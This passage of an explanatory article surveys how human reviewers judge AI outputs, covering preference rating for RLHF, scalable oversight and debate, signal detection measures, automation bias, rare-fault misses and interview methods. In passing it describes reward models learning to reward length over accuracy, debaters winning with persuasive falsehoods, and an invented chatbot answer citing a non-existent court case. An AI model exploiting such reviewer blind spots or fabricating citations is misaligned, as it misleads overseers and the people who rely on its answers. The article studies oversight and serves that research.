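# How human reviewers decide when they check AI outputs

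## Who checks AI outputs and why their judgement matters

In human review of AI outputs, a person judges what an AI system has produced or acts on an alert from one. These people are called annotators, raters, moderators, overseers or judges, among other names, and the word *reviewer* covers them all. Some of their verdicts become training data and so shape how a model behaves for everyone who later uses it. Others decide a single case, such as whether a post stays up, a patient comes back for more tests, or a piece of code goes live. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, describes this kind of everyday oversight as a safety layer within a larger risk management system, and adds that it cannot deal with every risk.

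| Reviewer | Sees | Decides | If the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | A prompt and two chatbot responses | Which response is better | The model learns to produce more of the worse kind |
| Content moderator | A flagged post | Whether it stays up | Harmful material spreads, or a legitimate post disappears |
| Exam proctor | An alert and footage of a candidate | Whether to treat it as cheating | An honest candidate faces an accusation, or a cheat passes |
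| Clinician or child-welfare screener | A scan or a case file, with a model's prediction | Whether to investigate further | An illness or a child at risk goes unnoticed, or a family goes through a needless inquiry |
| User of an AI agent | The result and a record of the agent's steps | Whether to accept it | The wrong booking or purchase stands |
| Programmer | Code from an agent, often with test results | Whether to merge it | A bug reaches the people who use the software |
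| Debate judge | Arguments from two AI systems | Which side is right | The more persuasive falsehood wins |

These jobs differ greatly in how people can find out that a verdict was wrong. In breast screening, later diagnoses can reveal errors. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied about 1.07 million women in England. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of them, and symptoms revealed it in another 2,046 within three years. No later event shows whether a rater picked the better of two chatbot responses. Labelling firms therefore tend to test their workers on items with known answers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which several people label the same item, the firm accepts the majority label,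 and it mixes in these "gold-standard" items to score its workers. On DiagnosUs, the medical labelling platform the paper studied, those scores determine who gets the leaderboard rewards. People who send an agent to book a flight are neither paid nor scored for checking the booking.

### How ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the method that turns ratings into model behaviour. Developers usually start with a language model they have already tuned on example answers. They show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They ask for a comparison rather than a score because people assign numerical rewards inconsistently, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

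A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the raters' choices. It assigns a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))), so two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its responses get higher scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

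The reward model learns only from raters' choices and has no access to whether a response was true or useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats those choices as noisy observations of an underlying measure of quality. Random errors tend to average out over many comparisons, but a bias that raters share does not. If raters who cannot judge the substance favour longer responses instead, the reward model learns to reward length, and it scores far more responses this way than any person will ever read.

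Newer methods still rely on human judgement but use it differently. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes two of them. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Constitutional AI has the model criticise and revise its own outputs against written principles. This reduces human labelling, but the result still depends on how good the principles are.

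### Scalable oversight and the case for studying judges

All of this assumes that the rater can tell the better response from the worse one. Scalable oversight is the field that studies what to do when that assumption weakens. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as the problem of supervising systems that may surpass people at most of the skills a task requires. The paper reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, and no known literature on scaling the human part of oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated research.

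*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), written when both were at OpenAI, had already argued that someone should study the human side of AI safety. It starts from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers must ask people many questions and train on the answers. Those answers add uncertainty beyond that of the machine learning, because people have biases, lack specialist knowledge, and can't work out the answers to some questions. Wording also affects the answers. According to OpenAI's own summary, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), judgements of how wrong an action is can shift depending on whether the word "morally" appears. Which way of asking gets better answers is an empirical question that work on algorithms cannot settle.

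Irving and Askell expect debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a human judge, to amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and will drop a bias once someone points it out could reach correct answers they would never have found alone. But if a judge enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed, they would reward the debater who confirms it, and training would produce more such arguments. So there may be a threshold of ability above which the scheme works and below which it makes things worse. Irving and Askell call this an intuition, and say that nobody knows whether people are above it.

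They proposed running the experiments with people in every role. Human debaters would stand in for the machines because no model in 2019 could hold a serious debate in ordinary language. Models now argue fluently, so that reason no longer applies, but the questions about the judges remain: how good people are without training, whether researchers can pick out the good ones, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, what training helps, which questions and styles of argument suit people best, and whether groups do better than individuals.

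Irving and Askell also explain how such experiments could mislead. They worry mainly that a scheme would look safe when it is not. Honest debaters might win only because the human liars were out of practice, and the experiments need questions with known answers, whereas the scheme is meant for questions without them. But they say that developers want to get good judgements rather than describe average ones, so they may train the judges, dismiss the poor ones, or give up on questions that people cannot handle. A negative result would also be useful, and they think it would be easier to believe than a positive one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that professional judges may assume a model is competent simply because someone is paying them to evaluate it, and says that research on scalable oversight had rarely examined this.

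### The verdict and what produced it

One of Irving and Askell's informal trials shows why counting right and wrong answers is not enough. Two experts, one of them lying, debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson judging them believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who had no idea what the judge was thinking, never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next trial, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the liar. These were single informal debates and prove little about debate. Still, the remedy came from knowing how the judge had gone wrong, which the verdict alone did not show.

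It can also be hard to tell from a correct verdict how the reviewer reached it. Suppose two raters each compare ten pairs of responses, and in eight pairs the more accurate response is also the longer one. The first rater looks up the facts and makes two mistakes, while the second always picks the longer response. Both agree with the answer key on eight pairs, so a manager who sees only the agreement score would think them equally good. If a new model's inaccurate responses are usually longer, so that the longer response is the more accurate one in only two of ten pairs, the first rater would still get about eight right, but the second would get only two.

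Asking reviewers for their reasons as well as their decisions is a partial remedy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models as reviewers. It counted a catch as "right-reason" only if the reviewer named the requirement that the faulty recommendation broke, and 98% of catches met this test. People may come up with their stated reasons after deciding, so researchers also use cognitive task analysis (structured interviewing and observation of skilled work) and think-aloud, in which reviewers voice their thoughts as they work.

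### Sensitivity and threshold

Even without knowing the process, it is possible to get more out of verdicts than a percentage correct. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of perception, treats each output as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is faulty. The reviewer rejects the output if the evidence passes a threshold. Let H be the catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then, in the form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives,

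d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1. The first quantity, d′, is sensitivity, or how far apart sound and faulty work look to this reviewer. The second, c, is where the reviewer puts the threshold, and a positive value means reluctance to reject. The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for sound and faulty work.

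Consider two reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Faults caught | Sound outputs rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 80 | 90 | 89.0% |
| Second reviewer | 0.50 | 0.016 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 50 | 14 | 93.6% |

The two reviewers are equally able to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, but the second demands more evidence before rejecting anything and so lets through half the faults. The second still makes the correct decision more often. Someone who approved all 1,000 outputs unread would be right 90% of the time, which also beats the first reviewer. Better tools or more knowledge might raise a low d′ (the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones), but a high c (the reluctance to reject) calls for a change in instructions, incentives or what the reviewer has come to expect.

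Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for people who oversee AI and extended it to unfair outputs, where somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Chen and colleagues found that AI reviewers can catch nearly all errors and still reject many correct outputs. Their five reviewers caught at least 99% of planted errors on average, however detailed the account of self-checking that came with the recommendation. But as that account grew longer, the most susceptible reviewer went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

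To use the measures, the researcher must know which outputs were faulty, and usually has to plant the errors. The measures also require some false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that if the false-alarm rate, F, is already at or near zero, a stricter threshold can't be distinguished from a loss of sensitivity.

### Automation bias, long watches and rare faults

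Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: people overlook problems that the system did not flag, and they act on advice that is wrong. The EU's AI Act, in a passage that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns into a checklist, calls for overseers of high-risk systems to remain aware of this bias. Awareness may not help much, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision does not by itself improve the outcome.

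Reviewers can also fail when they have no machine advice to rely on. People become worse at detecting occasional targets the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth established it in 1948 with observers who watched a clock hand for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps. Detection dropped after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement*, a review by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the drop, while urging the observers to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still dispute whether people become less able to distinguish targets, need stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop looking for a while.

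The effect may not carry over to experts who work through cases one by one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues followed 360 breast-screening readers through runs of up to 200 women's mammograms and found no fall in cancer detection. The share of women the readers recalled fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th, largely because they raised fewer false alarms. But these readers set their own pace, chose their own breaks and had to enter a decision for every woman. Watching an agent's activity scroll past is closer to what Mackworth's observers did.

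People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. This is the rarity effect, which the literature calls the low-prevalence effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, spreading them over nine months so that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in more than rarity, though radiologists would probably try harder in the clinic, where they thought the cases were real patients.

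Most of the effect seems to come from a change in the threshold. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had students look for a tool among other objects. When they weren't being filmed, they missed 6% of tools when half the displays contained one and 33% when only 2% did. Sensitivity fell only slightly, from 3.63 to 3.45, while the threshold, c, rose from 0.19 to 1.24, a difference about as large as the one between the two reviewers in the table. Tiredness doesn't explain the effect. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, measured alertness separately and found that people missed more targets when targets were rare, even though they were no less alert.

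These studies used images, and the results may differ for text or code. If the effect carries over, reviewers will get worse at catching the remaining faults as a model improves. Adding reviewers would not necessarily help. In data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students looking for cancerous blood cells missed 51.1% of them when one image in ten showed one. When each reviewer misses more than half, a majority vote can miss even more. If each of three independent voters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is under one half. The miss rate did rise as the researchers pooled more students' answers. In their field experiment on DiagnosUs, workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the images used to score them showed such cells, instead of a fifth. This improvement was in the unscored images, where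 the share stayed at a fifth.

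## Methods for finding out how a reviewer decides

Catch rates and false-alarm rates measure how often reviewers make mistakes, but not why. To learn why, researchers interview reviewers about cases they have handled, ask them to think aloud, or record where they look and what they click. The interview methods come from naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people make decisions on the job. Psychologists developed them with fire commanders, paramedics and tank crews.

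### Recognising a familiar situation

When the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s, the commanders rarely reported considering more than one option. Decision theorists have long recommended a different approach, in which people list every option, estimate the probability and value of each outcome, and choose the option with the highest expected value. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) sets out a model of how the commanders decided.

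In the recognition-primed decision model, an experienced person recognises a situation as typical of a kind they know. This gives them a sense of what they can achieve, which cues to watch, what will probably happen next, and how people usually respond. In the simplest case, they respond at once. For example, a commander who realises that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor calls a second alarm. With more time, they first imagine carrying out the response. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the plan or turn to the next most typical one. One commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass thought of the usual harness, realised it would not work, rejected another standard piece of equipment, and then chose a ladder belt, without comparing the three.

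A reviewer usually has fewer actions to choose from: approve, reject, refer the case to someone else, or look further. Most of the skill is therefore in recognising the type of output and what tends to go wrong with it. If the model holds for reviewers, an output that resembles sound work will prompt the usual response, approval, before anyone has looked for faults. Klein and MacGregor present the model as a description of how people manage to act reasonably, which doesn't guarantee the best result. They also built it from emergencies, whereas someone grading a chatbot's answer could take longer, but often doesn't. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers settled for good-enough supervision when reviewing an agent's work, and mostly skimmed.

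*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a more gradual process, in which overseers detect and interpret cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. On this account, a reviewer can miss a fault because the interface didn't show the cue, because they didn't notice it, or because they misjudged what it meant. These failures need different remedies, since a clearer display won't help a reviewer who saw the cue and thought it harmless.

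### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview in which a person goes through one real, difficult case several times. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) describe it in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* as a variant of John Flanagan's 1954 critical incident technique, with added questions about the cues and distinctions that experts rely on.

The interviewer and interviewee start by choosing an incident together. Klein and MacGregor recommend a recent one, usually from the previous three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed. They also look for errors. Expertise is easiest to see in cases that are neither routine nor completely new. In routine cases, experts struggle to describe what they know because much of it has become automatic. In a completely new kind of case, they have no relevant experience and are in effect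 novices.

Next, the interviewee tells the whole story with as little interruption as possible. The interviewer then goes back over it to build a timeline of what happened, how long it took, and what information the interviewee had at each moment. Drawing a map often helps. This second pass clears up inconsistencies and helps the interviewee remember details the first telling left out. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides ready-made forms for a version in which the interviewee corrects the timeline before the detailed questions begin.

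The interviewer uses those questions to find changes in how the person understood the situation. New information may make a goal more specific or force the person to abandon it, as when a fire officer realises that the fire is too advanced to put out and the residents must leave immediately. For each change, the interviewer asks what the person saw or heard, what they expected, and whether the case reminded them of an earlier one. One commander ordered a crowd to move back after remembering a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away.

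The interviewer also examines each decision point, a moment when the person could have acted differently. A moment counts even if the person never considered an alternative, as long as someone less experienced might have. Finally, the interviewer asks what-if questions: what would have happened without this action, where a novice would have gone wrong, and what missing information would have helped.

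Klein's group interviewed paramedics and compiled an inventory of cues for recognising heart attack victims, including before they showed standard symptoms. The inventory became the basis for a training video. But Klein and MacGregor found it particularly hard to recover the cues for decisions that people had made by recognition, because people had less conscious access to those cues. They had more success when people had had time to deliberate. They also acknowledge that the researchers relied largely on inference to analyse decision points.

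Interviews are also harder to use when reviewers make many quick decisions. A moderator may remember a troubling case for months, but a rater who compares a hundred pairs of responses a day will hardly remember any one of them. An interviewer could prompt the rater's memory with the saved output and a log of the session. Slower work is easier to study this way. Verostek, Griston and colleagues (2022), in *Making expert processes visible*, used a similar interview with 11 theoretical physicists, going through a recently completed research project several times with each. They learned when the physicists made simplifying assumptions and how they looked for analogies, which the published results would not have shown.

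### Applied cognitive task analysis

The critical decision method is one form of cognitive task analysis, which tends to require trained interviewers and a lot of time. In *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) developed a shorter form of cognitive task analysis for the US Navy, whose course designers had few trained interviewers and little time. It consists of three interviews and a table. Militello and Hutton presented it to a wider readership in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)* (1998).

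The interviewer starts with a task diagram, in which an expert divides the task into three to six steps and marks those that require judgement. The limit on the number of steps keeps the interviewer from spending the session on minor details. Later interviews cover only the marked steps.

In the knowledge audit, the interviewer goes through types of expertise that research has found in skilled people and asks for a real example of each:

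- knowing how a situation arose and where it is heading
- keeping the whole picture in mind
- noticing what others miss
- working efficiently without cutting corners
- improvising
- monitoring one's own performance
- spotting anomalies, including something that should have happened and did not
- knowing when equipment is misleading

For each example, the expert explains which cues and strategies they used and why a novice would have found it hard. The item on equipment is particularly relevant to people who act on AI alerts. Militello and colleagues observe that novices usually believe whatever their equipment shows. Hoffman's version of the question is about times when the expert's own judgement conflicted with the data or equipment.

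In a simulation interview, the expert works through a challenging scenario and then identifies its main events. For each event, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, how they read the situation, which cues mattered, and what mistakes an inexperienced person might make. Militello and colleagues found that the scenario did not have to be very realistic, and a paper exercise could be enough. Giving several experts the same scenario also lets the interviewer see where they disagree. This interview would be easy to adapt for reviewers, since a saved AI output can serve as the scenario.

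The cognitive demands table combines the answers. One row in the firefighting example is about where to search for victims after an explosion. Novices would probably start at the source, because that is the rule in most other incidents. An experienced commander starts where people are most likely to be and consults the safety sheets for any chemicals on the premises.

To test the method, the team taught it to graduate students in a two-hour introduction and a six-hour workshop, then sent them to interview fire commanders and naval electronic warfare technicians. The students consistently obtained information about experience-based skills and turned it into accurate training material. So beginners can collect useful material this way, but it is uncertain whether the experts relied on the cues they described.

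### An invented example: the grader and the missing court case

The following case is invented. A grader with legal training checks chatbot answers to questions about renting a home, and aims to finish each in five minutes. A tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit because of a worn carpet. The chatbot answers that ordinary wear is the landlord's responsibility and cites five court cases, the fourth of which does not exist. The grader passes the answer, and an audit finds the error a week later.

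The interviewer brings the saved answer and asks the grader for her account before mentioning the audit, so that hindsight does not affect it. Together they build a timeline. The grader read the question and recognised a common type. After 30 seconds she had read the conclusion and agreed with it. She spent the next two minutes opening the first two citations and found that both cases were real and relevant. She skimmed the rest and passed the answer after three and a half minutes. Then the interviewer asks about particular moments.

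| Interviewer's question | Grader's reply |
|---|---|
| What made you think the answer was sound? | The conclusion was right, and the first two cases checked out. |
| How did it compare with other deposit answers? | It was typical. The bad ones usually get the law wrong. |
| After checking two cases, what did you expect of the others? | That they would be real too. |
| What did you notice about the fourth citation? | It gave the parties, the year and a paragraph number. It had no link, but some older cases don't. |
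| What else could you have done at that point? | Searched the case database. That takes about two minutes, so I would have missed my target. |
| What if the conclusion had surprised you? | I would have looked up every case. |

In her replies, the grader mentions three cues that reassured her: a correct conclusion, two genuine citations, and a precise-looking reference. She also mentions a missing link, a warning sign that she says she saw and explained away. The interviewer can now fill in a row of the table, which here has an added column for possible support.

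| Decision | Cues | Why it is hard | Likely error | Possible support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to check the remaining citations | Correct conclusion; earlier citations genuine; detailed reference; missing link | A true conclusion can rest on an invented case, and a search takes most of the time left | Assuming that the unchecked citations are as good as the checked ones | An automatic search that marks cases absent from the database, with extra time to examine them |

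The row suggests that more legal training would do little for this grader, because she already knew the law and stopped checking partly as a result. But this evidence relies on her memory of three and a half minutes, and she might not have noticed the missing link until the interviewer pointed at the citation.

### Thinking aloud and its doubters

The researcher could have asked the grader to say her thoughts aloud while she worked instead of relying on memory. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave this method, called concurrent think-aloud, its theoretical basis in 1980. They reasoned that people can report the thoughts they are currently attending to, but not processes that never reach attention. Saying a thought that is already in words takes little extra effort, while putting an image into words takes longer. Explaining a thought can change what people do next, because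 they have to produce reasons that might not otherwise have occurred to them. The researcher therefore asks people to say whatever passes through their mind and intervenes only to remind them to keep talking.

In retrospective think-aloud, people report their thoughts after finishing a task, preferably right away. For a longer task, the researcher can play back a screen recording to help them remember. Talking afterward can't disturb the work, but people have more opportunity to forget things or make their thinking sound tidier than it was.

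Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had challenged such reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nearly always gave the quality of the stockings as their reason. No one mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't tell what caused their judgements and instead give whatever reason seems plausible. Similarly, a rater who tends to prefer the response on the right could sincerely say that it was clearer.

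Ericsson and Simon replied that most of this evidence came from asking people to explain their behaviour afterwards, which is harder than reporting a thought while having it. This is a reasonable defence of think-aloud, but if the shoppers never thought about position, thinking aloud would not have revealed its influence either. The objection is more serious for interviews. Klein and MacGregor cite Nisbett and Wilson when they warn that "why" questions can lead people to elaborate and so seem to know more about their own thinking than they do. This is a good reason to ask the grader what she saw and what she expected before asking for her reasons.

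Researchers can test whether talking changes the work by comparing people who talk with people who work in silence. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 such studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. When people said their thoughts aloud without having to describe or explain them, there was almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. An average near zero can still hide effects on particular tasks, and some experiments have found that talking makes people worse at recognising faces or solving puzzles that need a sudden insight.

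A researcher who asks for a justification with every verdict may therefore make the reviewers more careful and overestimate how many faults they normally catch. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (2021) describes a study in which researchers asked aerospace inspectors, at each action, both what they were thinking and how they had come to their decision. Only the question about current thoughts is close to plain think-aloud. Even when talking doesn't change performance, reviewers can leave out thoughts or invent them, and the invented ones do more damage because the analyst will treat them as real.

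### Gaze, clicks and time

Process tracing avoids some of these problems by recording behaviour during the decision. An eye tracker estimates where a person is looking many times a second, showing the order in which they examined things, how long they spent on each, and what they went back to. Researchers can track mouse movements as a cheaper substitute, as in work on how raters read chatbot responses. Logs record which links a reviewer opened and which tests they ran.

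Timing a review can rule out some explanations of how the reviewer decided. Adults read silently at roughly 240 words a minute, so reading a 600-word answer carefully takes about two and a half minutes. A reviewer who approves it after 20 seconds can't have read it all, even if they comment on its reasoning.

For the invented grader, a log could confirm that she opened only two cases, and an eye tracker could show whether she ever looked at the fourth citation. If she didn't, her account of noticing the missing link would look doubtful. If she did, she may have seen it and misjudged it, or she may have been thinking about something else. A long look is also ambiguous, since it can mean interest, suspicion or confusion. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by playing the gaze recording back to the reviewer and asking what they were thinking at each point.

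It is also possible to infer cues from verdicts, given enough of them. The lens model, which Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, trace to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work of 1952, uses two regression equations with the same cues:

reviewer's judgement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

actual quality = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error

Here x₁ might be an answer's length and x₂ the number of its citations. The b weights describe how strongly each cue predicts the reviewer's judgement, and the w weights how strongly it predicts real quality. If b₂ is large and w₂ is near zero, the reviewer's ratings follow the number of citations even though that number barely predicts quality. Because the reviewer doesn't have to explain anything, the method can reveal influences like those the stocking shoppers denied. But Klein and MacGregor point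 out that an equation can predict judgements well without resembling the thinking behind them. For example, longer answers may contain more detail, and the reviewer may care only about the detail. Showing reviewers answers that differ in length but not in content would help to separate the effect of length from that of detail.

### Planted errors

To fit the lens model's second equation or measure catch rates and false-alarm rates, researchers need outputs of known quality. They usually get these by planting errors, for example by putting defects into code before programmers review it.

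*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested how people review AI-generated plans for writing tasks. Participants saw a plan of four or six steps and a draft based on it. The researchers had inserted faults into the plans to measure whether participants relied on the AI too much or too little. Participants judged how ready the work was before and after an exercise meant to make them think harder, so the researchers could see whether the exercise had changed their minds.

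*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) combined a planted error with observation of people's behaviour. Data analysts at a large software company checked analyses that, in the scenario, an intern had produced with an AI assistant. The researchers recorded separately when an analyst suspected an error and when the analyst confirmed or rejected that suspicion. A simple catch rate would not distinguish an analyst who dropped a correct suspicion from one who never suspected anything.

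Planting errors involves a compromise between precision and realism. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. A narrower interval requires more errors. If the researcher makes errors common, though, the reviewer will probably catch a larger share than in ordinary work, because of the rarity effect. At a realistic rate of one error in 100 outputs, even 20 errors would require 2,000 outputs. Reviewers may also look harder if they suspect a test.

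The choice of errors also matters, because a reviewer's catch rate for invented citations is weak evidence of their ability to spot a subtly wrong argument. Researchers also need to check the supposedly sound outputs carefully. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a real fault that the researchers missed will appear to have raised a false alarm.

Planted errors can test what people say in interviews. The hypothetical grader said that a correct conclusion had reassured her, and that a surprising one would have made her look up every case. A researcher could insert invented court cases into two sets of answers, one with familiar conclusions and one with surprising ones. If graders caught far fewer of the invented cases in the familiar set, that would support her explanation. If they caught equally few in both, her explanation would look more like one of the plausible stories that Nisbett and Wilson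 described.

### When a reviewer's intuition can be trusted

Fire commanders' cues are worth collecting because fires behave in regular ways and commanders see the results of their decisions. In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied errors of intuition, and Klein, who had studied its successes, published a joint paper on when to trust it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises their conclusion that expert intuition is valid under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for people to learn, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn it through long practice with feedback.

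Reviewers can feel confident even when their work doesn't meet both conditions. A reviewer who has never learned of their mistakes may describe their cues as fluently as a fire commander, and an interviewer may be unable to tell the difference. Judging by how the jobs are usually organised, few kinds of review fully meet both conditions.

| Reviewer | Are there stable patterns to learn? | Does the reviewer learn of mistakes? |
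|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rater | Some, though a new model may make different errors | Seldom, except on items with known answers |
| Content moderator | Partly; both the rules and the language of posts change | Through audits and appeals, which mostly reveal what another person decided |
| Exam proctor | Probably few; anxious and dishonest candidates can behave alike | Only if an inquiry settles the matter |
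| Mammogram reader | Yes | Fairly soon if a recalled woman is healthy; perhaps years later for a missed cancer |
| Child-welfare screener | Weak ones | Mainly if a family comes to the agency's attention again |
| User of a web agent | Depends on the task | When a wrong booking causes trouble, if anyone traces it back |
| Programmer | Yes, for many kinds of bug | Within minutes for a crash; months later or never for a security flaw |
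| Debate judge | Unclear | In experiments with known answers, but not in the intended use |

Mammogram readers and programmers come closest to getting regular feedback, but even they find out about some mistakes much sooner than others. A mammogram reader who calls a healthy woman back for more tests may learn of the mistake within weeks, while one who misses a cancer doesn't find out for a long time. This could teach reviewers to avoid false alarms without making them any better at finding faults.

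Raters face a different problem because the models they judge keep changing. If an early model's false statements tend to be clumsily written, raters can learn to distrust clumsy prose. This stops helping once a later model writes false statements as smoothly as true ones, but raters who get no feedback have no reason to change their approach. Labelling firms do give raters feedback through items with known answers, but the firms can only use questions that somebody has already settled, and those may be easier than the rest of the work.

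Goldfarb and colleagues are more optimistic, and suggest that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis, law, finance and the evaluation of sensitive content may meet the conditions. This is plausible for diagnosis, but a good diagnostician may not be a good judge of AI answers about diagnosis. Doctors learn from what happens to their patients, whereas people who rate a chatbot's answers usually don't find out what the person who asked did next.

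### Cognitive task analyses of AI reviewers

Cognitive task analysis is well established in medicine. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) covers 80 studies, published between 1993 and 2019, of how clinicians made decisions in real clinical settings. Full analyses of how people check AI outputs appear to be scarce. Some research on AI uses the method for another purpose. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) draws on analyses of three scientific tasks, including genome annotation, to decide whether AI should automate a task, support the person doing it, or work on it with them.

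Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI interviewed senior experts for several hundred hours, showing them actual AI outputs and asking about the cues, comparisons and what-ifs behind their judgements. Experts from different professions tended to follow a similar order. They worked out what kind of response the question called for, looked at how the model had handled the question's assumptions, checked for signs of quality specific to their field, and then judged the answer as a whole. Forum AI used these findings to write standards, starting with AI answers about the news, and built automated judges to apply them.

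Other experts could apply the standards fairly consistently. Two of them were compared using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They scored 0.83 when classifying the type of source an answer cited and 0.72 when deciding whether an answer was politically neutral, but only 0.65 when deciding which way it leaned. The automated judge agreed with experts about which sources were poor far more often than did two AI coding agents that had written their own rubrics. It scored 0.79 on a similar scale, while the agents scored 0.30 and 0.03.

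This comparison does not isolate the value of the interviews, because Forum AI had also refined its judge against expert-labelled answers, which the coding agents did not have. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between experts does not show that the experts are right. They set out to write down what experts look for when they explain a judgement carefully. To find out what a tired or hurried expert skips, researchers would have to observe ordinary reviewing and plant errors to measure what reviewers miss.

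*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined disagreement more directly, through interviews with three psychiatrists about how they had rated AI responses to people's mental health questions. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered how the psychiatrist had interpreted each rating factor, whether they had gone by an overall impression, what boundaries they thought AI should observe, and where the disagreements came from. With only three raters, the study can't establish how common any approach is among psychiatrists. But it can help explain why raters disagree, since two raters may notice the same sentence and differ over whether an AI should have written it.

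## Raters choosing between two chatbot responses

Raters can explain in interviews how they interpret their instructions, but they can hardly say afterwards which paragraphs they skipped. So for *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recorded how 300 people read while comparing chatbot responses. Their dataset, PreferRead, contains 1,000 pairs of responses, with three raters for each pair. The paper appeared at the language-resources conference LREC in 2026.

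The researchers used process tracing, logging mouse movements and having raters pick a reason for each choice from a short list. They did not interview anyone or plant any errors. The study can therefore show what raters read and in what order, but not which cue determined a choice or whether the choice was right.

### What raters read and what they skipped

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. They earned $3 for completing a tutorial and comparing ten pairs of responses. The pairs came from a public dataset of conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train an assistant. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words. All of the text was blurred, and raters had to move the mouse over a passage to read it. Raters were told to read carefully and as normally as possible, and to go back to anything they wanted to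 reread.

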